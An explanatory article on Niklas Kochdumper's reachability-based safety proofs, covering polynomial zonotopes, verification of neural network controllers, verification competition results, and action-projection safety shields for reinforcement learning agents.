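# What set-based safety proofs can and cannot offer AI safety: the work of Niklas Kochdumper

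## Reachable sets and Kochdumper's case for safety guarantees

Reachability analysis is a way of proving that a machine is safe. A computer works out every state the machine could reach, allowing for uncertainty about its starting state and the disturbances acting on it, and checks that none of those states is dangerous. The method belongs to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish properties of hardware, software and physical systems. Niklas Kochdumper has worked on reachability analysis since his doctorate. In recent years he has applied it to neural networks that control physical systems and to reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error.

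Kochdumper earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) under Matthias Althoff, with the thesis *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). He then held postdoctoral posts at Stony Brook University and Université Paris Cité, and a junior professorship at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt. He has been professor of spacecraft control at TUM since early 2026. TUM's staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Niklas Kochdumper*, dates the appointment to February, while its interview with him, *Appointment with... Niklas Kochdumper*, gives 1 March.

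### Why test runs prove little

The state of a machine is a list of numbers, such as a car's position, speed and heading. A test run follows the machine from one starting state under one history of disturbances (gusts, bumps, sensor noise). But the starting state can vary continuously and the disturbances can change at every instant, so there are infinitely many possible runs, and a tester can observe only finitely many.

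The gap matters in practice. In their survey *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small model with three state variables and four modes, each with its own equations of motion. Only six of 5,000 random runs entered the second mode. If that mode had been the dangerous one, a tester who stopped after 500 runs would more likely than not have missed it. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

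If $N$ independent random runs all pass, a tester can still be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/N$, but that rate depends on how the tester draws the runs. Suppose the test picks an independent gust for each of 20 time steps. The chance that all twenty fall in the top tenth of the allowed range is 1 in $10^{20}$, so the test will practically never include a steady crosswind, even though steady crosswinds are ordinary weather.

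Testing is still a good way to find faults. *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (2020), a survey of test methods that need no knowledge of a system's internals, acknowledges that proving the absence of failures by sampling may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples, and recommends these methods for finding failures quickly. They are often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. Chen and Sankaranarayanan add that targeted searches for counterexamples have had more success in industry than exhaustive proof. The case for computing with sets therefore rests on situations where someone needs to know that no failure exists and can write down a model good enough to prove it.

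### Computing every run at once

A trolley starts somewhere between 0 and 1 metre along a track and rolls at between 1 and 2 metres per second. Three seconds later, it is somewhere between 3 and 7 metres along the track. This range covers every starting point and every way the speed could have varied, and calculating it takes two sums and no simulation. The range is the trolley's reachable set at three seconds, which is the set of all states the system can be in at that time, given every allowed start and disturbance.

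For a system whose state $x$ changes according to $\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t), w(t))$, the general definition is

$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\, \xi(t; x_0, w(\cdot)) \mid x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ w(\tau) \in \mathcal{W} \text{ for all } \tau \in [0,t] \,\}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the state at time $t$ of the run that begins at $x_0$ under the disturbance history $w(\cdot)$, and $\mathcal{X}_0$ is the set of allowed starting states. The disturbance set $\mathcal{W}$ is the bounded set of values that unmodelled influences are assumed to take. The disturbance can take any value in $\mathcal{W}$ at any moment. There are no probabilities, so the steady crosswind counts as much as the random gusts.

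Unsafe sets express the safety requirements as states the system must never enter. In his thesis, Kochdumper gives the examples of a chemical reactor whose temperature must stay below a threshold and a driverless car that must not collide with other traffic. The system is safe if its reachable set never overlaps an unsafe set.

For most systems, no algorithm can compute the exact reachable set. Eugene Asarin, who later supervised Kochdumper in Paris, proved with Maler and Pnueli that whether a system can reach a given region is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. This holds even for systems with three state variables that move at a constant velocity within each of several regions. A program can instead compute an enclosure, also called an outer-approximation, which certainly contains the exact reachable set but may be larger.

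How good an enclosure is depends a great deal on what shapes the program can store. A standard choice is the zonotope, a convex and centrally symmetric set made from a centre $c$ and fixed vectors $g_1, \dots, g_l$, called generators, each scaled by its own factor between −1 and 1:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{l} \alpha_i\, g_i \ \Big|\ \alpha_i \in [-1,1] \,\Big\}.$$

Zonotopes suit linear systems, those whose rate of change is a matrix $A$ times the state plus a disturbance. To move a reachable set $\Omega$ forward by a time step $\delta$, the program multiplies it by the matrix $e^{A\delta}$ and adds a set $\mathcal{V}$ that covers the possible effects of the disturbance during the step: $\Omega_{i} = e^{A\delta}\,\Omega_{i-1} \oplus \mathcal{V}$. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every point of one set to every point of the other. Both operations are easy for zonotopes, because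 the program only has to multiply the centre and each generator by the matrix, then sum the two centres and pool the generators. A further margin covers the curved paths that runs take between time points.

The list of generators grows with each step, so the program must occasionally replace the shortest ones with a box that contains them. The box is slightly too big, and in some algorithms later steps magnify the excess. Even so, Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that these methods have handled linear systems with more than a billion state variables. For nonlinear systems, their survey gives a figure of tens of variables.

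Part of the difficulty with nonlinear systems is shape. A zonotope is convex: the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The reachable set of a nonlinear system generally is not, and a convex shape drawn around a bent one takes in a good deal of empty space. A program can cut the set into small convex pieces, but that is expensive. The other way out is a shape that bends. A polynomial zonotope is a zonotope whose factors may be multiplied together and raised to powers. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, illustrate it with a set in the plane. It consists of all points $(x, y)$ with

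$$x = 4 + 2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + 2\alpha_1^3\alpha_2 + \beta_1, \qquad y = 4 + 2\alpha_2 + 2\alpha_1^3\alpha_2,$$

where each of the factors $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1$ may take any value between −1 and 1.

Without the $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1$ terms, the set is an ordinary zonotope, a parallelogram with corners at (1, 2), (5, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 6). The $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$ terms bend the parallelogram, and the $\beta_1$ term widens the result by 1 to the left and right.

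The set contains the points (0, 4) and (8, 8), which both have $\alpha_2 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = -1$, with $\alpha_1 = -1$ for the first and $\alpha_1 = 1$ for the second. The point (4.5, 6.25) lies on the straight line between them but outside the set, because a second coordinate of 6.25 requires $\alpha_1$ to be at least 0.5, which makes the first coordinate at least 5.25. Because the set bends around this point, the polynomial zonotope would avoid a small obstacle there, but any convex enclosure of the set, however carefully computed, would overlap it.

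Polynomial zonotopes existed before Kochdumper's work, but the earlier format stored a generator for every possible product of factors up to a chosen degree. His thesis gives the example of a one-dimensional set with 20 factors, the sum of nineteen of them and the tenth power of the twentieth, for which that format needs 30,045,015 generators. The sparse version stores only the products that occur, so it needs twenty. Calculations with its $\alpha$ factors are exact but slow, while those with its $\beta$ factors are fast but often overestimate the set, so a program normally assigns large generators to the $\alpha$ factors and small ones to the $\beta$ factors. Because each $\alpha$ remains the same variable from step to step, the program can trace part of a reachable set back to the starting states that led there. His later work on learning agents uses this property, called dependency preservation.

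### What follows from an enclosure

The enclosure $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$ contains the reachable set $\mathcal{R}$ by construction. So if $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$ does not intersect the unsafe set $\mathcal{F}$, neither does $\mathcal{R}$, and every run the model allows is safe over the period computed. If $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$ does intersect $\mathcal{F}$, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain a state the system can reach, or only states that the computation added.

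Chen and Sankaranarayanan computed an enclosure of the blood glucose levels that a patient with type 1 diabetes could reach over 24 hours under each of two settings of an automated insulin pump. For one setting the enclosure stayed below 260 mg/dl, which proves the bound for the modelled patient. For the other, the analysis could not prove it. The second setting may be dangerous, or it may be as safe as the first, with an enclosure too loose to prove it. Rejecting every controller whose proof fails would therefore discard some safe ones, but an engineer who dismisses a failed proof as a false alarm has no guarantee.

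Kochdumper's thesis also develops inner-approximations, sets that certainly lie inside the exact reachable set, which can prove a system unsafe. If one of them touches the unsafe set, some modelled run violates the requirement. For linear systems, *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) combines inner-approximations with enclosures in an automatic procedure. The algorithm computes an enclosure and a bound $\varepsilon$ on its error, so that every point of the enclosure lies within $\varepsilon$ of a state the system can reach. Because the exact reachable set of such a system at any one moment is convex, trimming a margin of width $\varepsilon$ from the enclosure leaves an inner-approximation. If the enclosure misses the unsafe set, the system is safe; if the trimmed set hits it,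 the system is unsafe; otherwise the program tightens $\varepsilon$ and tries again.

With this procedure, an inconclusive answer becomes a reason to compute for longer, which makes it much less of a limitation. But the refinement could in principle go on forever if the exact set only touches the edge of the unsafe set, and the procedure covers only linear systems. Neural networks are nonlinear, so analyses of the systems that matter most to AI still often end inconclusively.

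Even a successful proof applies only to a model of the system, and with most of these methods it covers only a finite period. Kochdumper points out that a real system always behaves slightly differently from its model, however accurate the model is.

### Why Kochdumper wants guarantees for AI

In his thesis, submitted in September 2021, Kochdumper argued for formal verification on the grounds that driverless cars, surgical robots and robots that work alongside humans put lives at risk whenever they fail. He saw verification as a key to introducing such machines faster. He mentioned artificial intelligence as part of the industrial background, but did not yet cite the opacity of neural networks as a reason for verification.

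Kochdumper makes his case for safety guarantees on his Paris research page, which is undated but describes the post he took up in 2024. He calls the lack of such guarantees "a major concern" about AI, despite its impressive results, and considers it more severe because it is often "completely unclear to the human what exactly the neural network has learned". He proposes verifying neural networks, either alone or together with the systems they control, and placing a safety shield between a learning agent and the machine to block unsafe actions. He writes that these guarantees make it easier to use AI in safety-critical applications. He also suggests that missing guarantees are "probably one of the main reasons" why autonomous cars had not yet appeared on a large scale, but the page offers no evidence for this conjecture.

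His new group at TUM makes the same two complaints on its 2026 research page, that rigorous guarantees are lacking and that the limited interpretability of networks makes this worse. In the interview, published after he took up the chair in March 2026, he applies the argument to spaceflight. Reinforcement learning could save fuel, for instance when a spacecraft collects debris, but what the system has learned is often not transparent, and a poor decision in orbit can have serious consequences. His first project at TUM is therefore reinforcement learning with safety guarantees, using filters that review the AI's decisions and correct potentially unsafe ones. A doctoral job advertisement from his group, *Sicheres Reinforcement Learning für Autonome Raumfahrtsysteme*, with a deadline of 1 May 2026, describes standard reinforcement learning methods as unsuitable for safety-critical spaceflight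 because they lack formal guarantees.

Kochdumper wants proofs partly because neural networks are opaque, but a proof does not make a network any less opaque. It shows where the machine can go rather than what the network has learned, and for a spacecraft approaching a piece of debris, that may be enough. This approach works when somebody can describe the danger in advance as a region of the state space, as they can with a collision. Kochdumper's stated concern is with physical systems of this sort, and neither the research pages nor the interview mentions language models, extinction risk or the regulation of AI.

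Besides space, the interview covers reproducibility. Asked what change he hopes for, Kochdumper calls it one of the greatest challenges in science, particularly where AI is involved, because the more complex a method becomes, the harder it is for others to reproduce its results. He wants researchers to publish their code and scripts with their papers, and he could imagine conferences making their existing requirements more binding. The main conference on hybrid systems gave him its repeatability award in 2020, 2021 and 2025, and he published the code behind the reachability chapter of his thesis so that others could rerun it. Reproducibility also matters for his own guarantees, because a reachability proof for a real controller comes from a computation too long to check by hand, and a reader without the code has to take it on trust.

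## Verifying a trained neural network controller

A neural network controller takes the state of a machine as input at regular intervals and outputs a command, such as a steering angle. Open-loop verification tries to prove something about the network alone, for example that it never commands a left turn when an obstacle is close on the left. But whether a turn is dangerous also depends on how fast the car is going and how it responds to the steering, so safety usually requires closed-loop verification, which tries to prove something about the network together with the physical system it controls. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for both, with the closed loop as its main application.

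### Passing a set through a network

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function is ReLU, $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Others, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), are smooth S-shaped curves.

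Weighted sums are as easy for polynomial zonotopes as for ordinary ones. Activation functions are the obstacle, since none of these three is a polynomial. The method therefore replaces each of them with a quadratic and keeps track of the error. For every neuron in a layer, the program

1. computes the set of sums that can reach the neuron, with a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$;
2. fits a quadratic $g(x) = a_1x^2 + a_2x + a_3$ to the activation function between $l$ and $u$;
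3. maps the set of sums through the quadratic;
4. bounds the difference between the activation function and the quadratic on $[l, u]$, and adds that interval to the result.

The outputs of all the neurons form the input set of the next layer. In step 3, the program replaces products that involve $\beta$ factors with new $\beta$ factors, which makes the set slightly too large. Step 4 turns an approximation into an enclosure, if we ignore rounding errors and errors in the physical model.

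A ReLU neuron whose input is always positive or always negative needs no approximation, because the function is then exactly $x$ or exactly 0. If the input can have either sign, the program can use the quadratic that touches zero at $l$ with zero slope and equals $u$ at $u$:

$$g(x) = \frac{u\,(x-l)^2}{(u-l)^2}.$$

On $[-1, 1]$ this gives $0.25x^2 + 0.5x + 0.25$. The quadratic equals ReLU at both ends and exceeds it by 0.25 at zero, so the error, ReLU minus quadratic, lies in $[-0.25, 0]$. The linear method for ordinary zonotopes uses the line $0.5x + 0.25$, whose error lies in $[-0.25, 0.25]$, a band twice as wide.

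On $[-1, 9]$, however, the same formula leaves a wider band than the line does, about 1.87 against 0.9. Kochdumper and colleagues warn that the formula loses accuracy when one bound is much larger than the other, and they suggest trying several fits and keeping the one with the smallest error. For sigmoid and tanh, they usually got better results by fitting the quadratic to ten points spread over the range. To bound the error of that fit, the program samples the difference between the function and the quadratic on a fine grid, then uses a limit on the slope of that difference to bound it between grid points, which adds a margin of 0.001.

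### Joining the network to the machine

Most neural network controllers run on digital hardware, so the command changes only at fixed times. At the start of each control cycle, the program passes the current reachable set through the network to find the possible commands, then combines states and commands into one set. A reachability algorithm for nonlinear systems follows this set to the end of the cycle, treating the command as a state variable that does not change. The program then drops the commands and starts the next cycle from the remaining states. It also encloses the states between control times, so the check does not miss a collision with an obstacle during a cycle.

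States and commands share the same $\alpha$ factors, so each command stays linked to the states that produce it. A system with one state variable and a one-neuron controller shows why this matters. The state $x$ starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and the next state is $x - \text{ReLU}(x)$. The controller brings a positive state to 0 and leaves a negative one unchanged, so the true range of the next state is $[-1, 0]$.

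A calculation with intervals knows only that the state lies in $[-1, 1]$ and the command in $[0, 1]$. Subtracting one from the other gives $[-2, 1]$. The value −2 comes from combining the state −1 with the command 1, which the controller never issues in that state. With the linear method, the next state is $0.5x - 0.25 - e$ with an error $e$ in $[-0.25, 0.25]$, and the range shrinks to $[-1, 0.5]$. With the quadratic, it is

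$$x - 0.25(x+1)^2 - e = -0.25(x-1)^2 - e, \qquad e \in [-0.25, 0],$$

which ranges over $[-1, 0.25]$. If states above 0.4 were unsafe, only the polynomial zonotope would prove this system safe.

The final check can lose that advantage if it uses the method's quick formula for bounding a polynomial zonotope, which treats $x$ and $x^2$ as if they could vary separately. For this set, the formula gives $[-1, 0.5]$, which is no better than the linear method. The program uses the quick formula in step 1 because finding exact bounds for every neuron would take too long.

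The interval calculation ignores which command belongs to which state, and its overestimate grows with every cycle. It gives $[-3, 1]$ after two cycles and $[-4, 1]$ after three, while the linear zonotope tightens to $[-1, 1/3]$ and then $[-1, 1/4]$. Ignoring the dependency can therefore make a controller that steadily corrects errors look unstable.

### Tests on controllers

Kochdumper and colleagues first tested their method on the open-loop problem using ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. On five selected network-property pairs, the method took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds. It was the fastest tool on one pair, and the tool nnenum was faster on the other four. They used quadratics only in the first two layers and linear approximations after that, and split the input set where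 necessary. These proofs cover the networks' advice but do not establish that the aircraft stay apart.

The closed-loop results were much stronger. The table shows six of the benchmarks, in which the tools had to prove that the system reaches a goal or avoids an unsafe region.

| System | State variables | Controller | Polynomial zonotopes | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 1 layer of 500 ReLU | 3 s | JuliaReach 93 s, Sherlock 526 s |
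| Airplane | 12 | 3 layers of 100 ReLU | 7 s | JuliaReach 29 s, Sherlock failed |
| Cruise control (ACC) | 6 | 5 layers of 20 ReLU | 2 s | JuliaReach 1 s, Sherlock 4 s |
| Cruise control (ACC) | 6 | 3 layers of 20 tanh | 2 s | POLAR 312 s, Verisig 2.0 1,512 s |
| B5 | 3 | 3 layers of 100 tanh | 2 s | POLAR 31 s, Verisig 2.0 168 s |
| B2 | 2 | 2 layers of 20 tanh | failed | POLAR 3 s, three others failed |

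The computation times for the competing methods come from their own publications, so they were measured on different computers. The one-second gap on the ReLU cruise controller is therefore meaningless, but hardware is unlikely to explain a difference between 2 seconds and 312 seconds.

B2 is one of the smallest problems in the set, so network size cannot explain the failure, and the paper gives no other explanation. POLAR, which approximates neurons with a different family of polynomials, proved the same property in three seconds. The controller therefore satisfies the property, and the earlier proof failed because the enclosure was too loose.

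### Why larger networks are harder

For ReLU networks, a program can in principle compute the exact output set by splitting the set wherever a neuron's input changes sign and handling each piece separately. In the one-neuron example, the pieces $[-1, 0]$ and $[0, 1]$ give the true range $[-1, 0]$. But a network with $v$ neurons may need up to $2^v$ convex pieces, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. In a closed loop, the pieces also multiply from cycle to cycle. Early tools limited the number of pieces by merging them into larger convex sets or boxes, which lost much of the precision gained by splitting.

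Enclosures avoid this explosion but become looser with depth. Error added in one layer widens the input ranges of the next, so more ReLU neurons can receive inputs of either sign and each error band grows. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, measured the effect on two tanh classifiers trained for the same task, each with 200 neurons per layer and about 99% accuracy. They tried to prove that the predicted label stays constant in a small box around each point of the input plane, using the same box size for both networks. The proof failed on 40% of the plane for the network with three hidden layers and on 52% for the one with six. Some of those failures are correct, because a box that crosses the boundary between two classes contains two labels. But most of the increase probably comes from looser enclosures,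 since both networks learned the same task.

The descriptions of the sets grow too. A quadratic layer turns $h$ generators with $\alpha$ factors into $h(h+3)/2$, so ten become 65 after one layer, 2,210 after two, and about 2.4 million after three. The program has to merge duplicates and replace small generators with a box, which loosens the enclosure again. Kochdumper and colleagues recommend doing this after every layer of a deep network, or using linear approximations in some layers, since these add no products. They left open how a program should choose between these options for each layer.

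Splitting the input set restores precision, because a smaller set leaves fewer neurons undecided. But halving every input once produces 32 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 4,096 for the 12 state variables of the airplane. A small colour image with 3,072 pixel values would produce 2^3,072 pieces, far too many to analyse. A program can save work by splitting only the direction that causes the most imprecision, but it must still repeat the whole analysis for each piece.

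### What tools can verify in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives a more current picture of the open-loop problem than the 2022 timings. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. It pushes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that year's main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 solved and no answers marked wrong. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, one of Kochdumper's co-authors on the 2022 paper, created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

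Kochdumper and his co-authors built their method into CORA, a reachability toolbox from TUM. A TUM team without him later entered CORA in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). It came fourth of seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and sixth of 13 in 2026. Both entries used ordinary zonotopes and extensive splitting. For networks on their own, quickly computed bounds on many small pieces have done better than precise shapes. The case for precise shapes is stronger in a closed loop, because the error from one cycle feeds into the next.

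| Problem set (2026) | Network size | Property | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | limits on turn advice | 186 of 186, by three tools |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | same label when chosen pixels vary | 18 of 18 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 parameters | the controlled system is stable | 80 of 80, by two tools |
| Safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | the system stays in a safe region | 12 of 12, by three tools |
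| Hard image classifiers | six convolutional networks | same label under small pixel changes | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | same label under small pixel changes | disputable: 123 or 200 of 200 |

The original verification runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve each problem within a 116-second limit.

VGG16's 138 million parameters can overstate the difficulty of its verification problems, because some vary only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. Difficulty depends more on how far the inputs can move and how many neurons this leaves undecided than on the number of parameters. The problems for the hard image classifiers are harder than usual, because their proposer picked many of them for being slow or unsolved. Across all 60,000 test problems for those networks, α,β-CROWN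 had run out of time on about 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

For the vision transformers, a tool called ACT received credit for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN solved 123. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tool that wrongly answered "proved" could go unnoticed, because the proposers had removed most problems with counterexamples. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other problem sets as incorrect, so 123 is the safer figure. Even α,β-CROWN had one answer marked wrong, on problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that others can check.

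The two control problems are the closest to Kochdumper's subject, and their networks are the smallest in the table. In the quadrotor set, a single network combines the controller, a model of the flight dynamics and a Lyapunov function, which is a quantity like energy that must keep falling for the system to settle. The safety certificates are networks that mark out a region of states. The verifier checks that every state in the region meets the safety constraints and that the controller keeps the system inside it. Such a proof holds for all time, while most reachability proofs cover only a limited period. But someone must first train a valid certificate, and six of the 12 problems had counterexamples.

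A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural network control. Xie and Alanwar ran several of its published problems, including the cruise controller with a tanh network and TORA, a mechanical system with four state variables. Every method they tried proved the required property, and the polynomial methods being compared gave enclosures that agreed to eight digits. These problems are now too easy to reveal differences between such methods, so Xie and Alanwar enlarged the starting sets until the proofs failed.

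### What Chebyshev polynomials add

The comparison was between Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials as replacements for a nonlinear function. A Taylor polynomial matches the function's value and derivatives at one point, so it is accurate near that point. The sigmoid's Taylor series around zero stops converging at a distance of $\pi$, and beyond that, adding terms increases the error. A Chebyshev polynomial is fitted to the whole interval and becomes more accurate as its degree rises. On $[-4, 4]$, the degree-10 Taylor polynomial has an error of up to 3.46, more than three times the sigmoid's range, while the Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree has an error of at most 0.00044.

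The gain in a closed loop is much smaller. With Chebyshev polynomials, Xie and Alanwar could prove results for sigmoid and tanh controllers from starting sets 1.05 to 1.67 times as wide as with Taylor polynomials. In the TORA problem with a sigmoid controller, the Taylor method worked for a starting box 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev method for one 102 times the published width. They found no gain for ReLU controllers. Their program also encloses the set it carries forward in a box at every step, and the looseness this adds limits both methods.

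The change may be modest for Kochdumper's neuron approximations. He and his co-authors had already found that fitting over the whole range usually beat Taylor polynomials, and Xie and Alanwar do not compare their method with such a fit. Their error formulas could, however, replace the fine sampling grid. The larger benefit may be in the physical part of the control loop, where the 2022 method still relies on a Taylor-based algorithm. Xie and Alanwar's proofs are narrower in one respect, because they apply to a step-by-step model of the machine and do not cover its motion between steps.

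### The distance to language models

None of these results comes close to verifying a large language model. Ladner and colleagues include 1,080 problems about text, some on recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and two tools solved them all. But the verified networks have about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs do not cover the larger language model that turns each sentence into numbers before these networks classify it.

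*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) scales up to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the predicted next token, roughly a word or part of a word, stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. It doubles its error bounds because doing so eliminated the wrong verdicts found in testing, so the resulting bounds are useful evidence but not a proven enclosure. When a controller is too large to verify, engineers can instead add a safety shield that checks each action, without analysing the network.

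## Shielding a reinforcement learning agent

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its network to earn more. The network keeps changing during training, so a proof about one version does not cover the next. A safety shield can stay the same throughout. The one that Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2023) present in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis* replaces an action it cannot prove safe with the closest one it can. This is called action projection. At each decision, the program

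1. encloses the states the machine can reach over a short horizon, for all allowed actions at once;
2. works out which actions keep the machine out of the unsafe sets;
3. lets the agent's action through if it is one of these, and otherwise substitutes the closest one that is.

The computation needed for a check grows with the number of state variables and obstacles, but not with the size of the network, because the program uses only the network's output. For the same reason, the same shield works for any controller.

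### Tracing states back to actions

Step 2 relies on dependency preservation because the program must determine which action leads to which part of the reachable set. In *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2020) worked out which calculations preserve dependencies. Suppose the program must track where the function $2x^2$ sends the point 2 in the interval $[-1, 3]$. If it stores the interval by its endpoints, the point is 25% of −1 plus 75% of 3. The function turns the interval into $[0, 18]$, and the same percentages of the new endpoints give 13.5 instead of the correct 8. A polynomial zonotope stores the interval as $1 + 2\alpha$, with the point at $\alpha = 0.5$. The function turns this into $2 + 8\alpha + 8\alpha^2$, which equals 8 at $\alpha = 0.5$.

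They used this property to extract the reachable set for a subset of the starting states without repeating the analysis. The shield applies the same property to actions. As in closed-loop verification, the program treats the action as a constant state variable, but here the starting set includes every allowed action. Each choice of values for the $\alpha$ factors then represents one action, while the $\beta$ factors cover disturbances and approximation errors.

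The shield describes an obstacle as a region bounded by flat faces, the set of states $x$ with $a_l^\top x \le b_l$ for every face $l$. A state is outside if it lies beyond at least one face. An action is therefore safe at a given time if

$$a_l^\top p(\alpha) - \sum_j \left| a_l^\top g_j \right| > b_l \quad \text{for at least one face } l.$$

Here $p(\alpha)$ is the state the action leads to if all the $\beta$ factors are zero, and the vectors $g_j$ are the generators of those factors. The sum is the furthest the factors can move the state back towards the obstacle.

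A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but an average of the two manoeuvres may hit it, so the set of safe actions is often non-convex. For every obstacle and time interval that could produce a collision, variables that are either 0 or 1 determine which face of the obstacle the car must stay beyond. Finding the closest safe action therefore becomes a mixed-integer optimization problem, which combines these yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities.

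### A worked correction

Kochdumper and his co-authors illustrate the method with a system that starts at $(0, 0)$ and follows

$$\dot{x}_1 = 4 + 2x_2u_1 + w_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = 1.7 + u_1u_2$$

for one second. The action $(u_1, u_2)$ stays constant, with $u_1 = -0.5 + 0.5\alpha_1$ and $u_2 = 1 + \alpha_2$, and the disturbance $w_1$ lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The reachable set after one second is

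$$x_1 = 3.4 + 0.34\alpha_1 + (0.25 - 0.49\alpha_1)\,\alpha_2 + 0.25\,(1 + \alpha_2)\,\alpha_1^2 + 0.01\beta_1,$$
$$x_2 = 1.2 + 0.5\alpha_1 - 0.5\alpha_2 + 0.5\alpha_1\alpha_2.$$

The paper prints the last term of $x_1$ as $0.1\beta_1$, but the stated disturbance implies $0.01\beta_1$. The paper's final answer of (0.04, 0.2) also fits $0.01\beta_1$ better, since $0.1\beta_1$ would give about (0.012, 0.19).

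A state is unsafe if both $4x_1 + x_2 \ge 14$ and $x_1 + 4x_2 \ge 8$. The agent proposes the factors (0.3, 0), which stand for the action (−0.35, 1). That action leads to roughly the state (3.52, 1.35), where the left-hand sides are about 15.4 and 8.9, so the action is unsafe.

A safe action has to bring one of the sums below its limit, whatever the disturbance. For the second sum, this means

$$0.25\,(1 + \alpha_2)\,\alpha_1^2 + 2.34\alpha_1 - (1.75 - 1.51\alpha_1)\,\alpha_2 < -0.21.$$

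The closest factors on the edge of this region are about (0.035, 0.17), which is 0.32 from the proposal. Bringing the first sum below 14 would take a change of at least 0.70, so the program adjusts the second sum instead. The corrected action, about (−0.48, 1.17), brings the second sum to 7.99, which leaves just enough room for the disturbance.

"Closest" means closest in the factors, so the program measures each change relative to the range allowed for that command. The correction also puts the machine as near to the unsafe set as the proof allows, which affects both later decisions and learning.

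### Tests on cars and drones

Holding one action for the whole horizon would rule out many safe manoeuvres, so in both car tests the plan could change the action once, halfway through, and the program made a new plan before the old one ended. For vehicles, the program also replaces the reachable set of the centre point with the space the whole vehicle could occupy.

| Test | State variables | Horizon | Reachable sets computed in advance | Average time to correct an action |
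|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1TENTH model car | 5 | 2 s | 5 | 0.14 s |
| Simulated traffic | 4 | 0.8 s | 60 | 0.043 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 0.5 s | 256 | 0.004 s |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 10 | 3 s | 1 | not reported |

The F1TENTH, a model racing car half a metre long, drove at up to 0.5 metres per second in this test. Its agent had trained in simulation, without the shield, on four maps that resembled the real course. On that course the car crashed into an obstacle when unshielded, but avoided it and reached the goal when the shield ran on the car's own processor. The test shows that the method is fast enough for a small machine at low speed, but it does not measure how often the shielded car would fail.

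The traffic test used 2,000 simulated scenarios. Without the shield, Kochdumper and colleagues recorded ten collisions, and the agent reached its goal in 1,907 scenarios. With the shield, there were no collisions and the agent reached its goal in 1,925 scenarios, so the added safety did not reduce performance in this test. At most ten of the 18 extra arrivals can come from prevented collisions, so the shield must also have helped in at least eight scenarios where the agent had failed without crashing.

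The planar quadrotor had to follow a path that ran partly through an unsafe region. One agent trained without any safety information, another lost reward for each violation, and a third trained with the shield. The penalized agent converged after 2 million training steps and the other two after 400,000. Only the agent trained with the shield committed no violations during training. After training, the penalized agent still entered the unsafe region. The shield kept out both the agent trained with it and the agent trained without safety information, which received the shield only after training. Of these two, the agent trained with the shield flew more smoothly.

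This result comes from one task and one penalty, so it cannot show that penalties always fail, and a heavier penalty might have worked here. But an agent trained with a penalty learns to avoid violations by committing them, which is a problem if it trains on a real machine.

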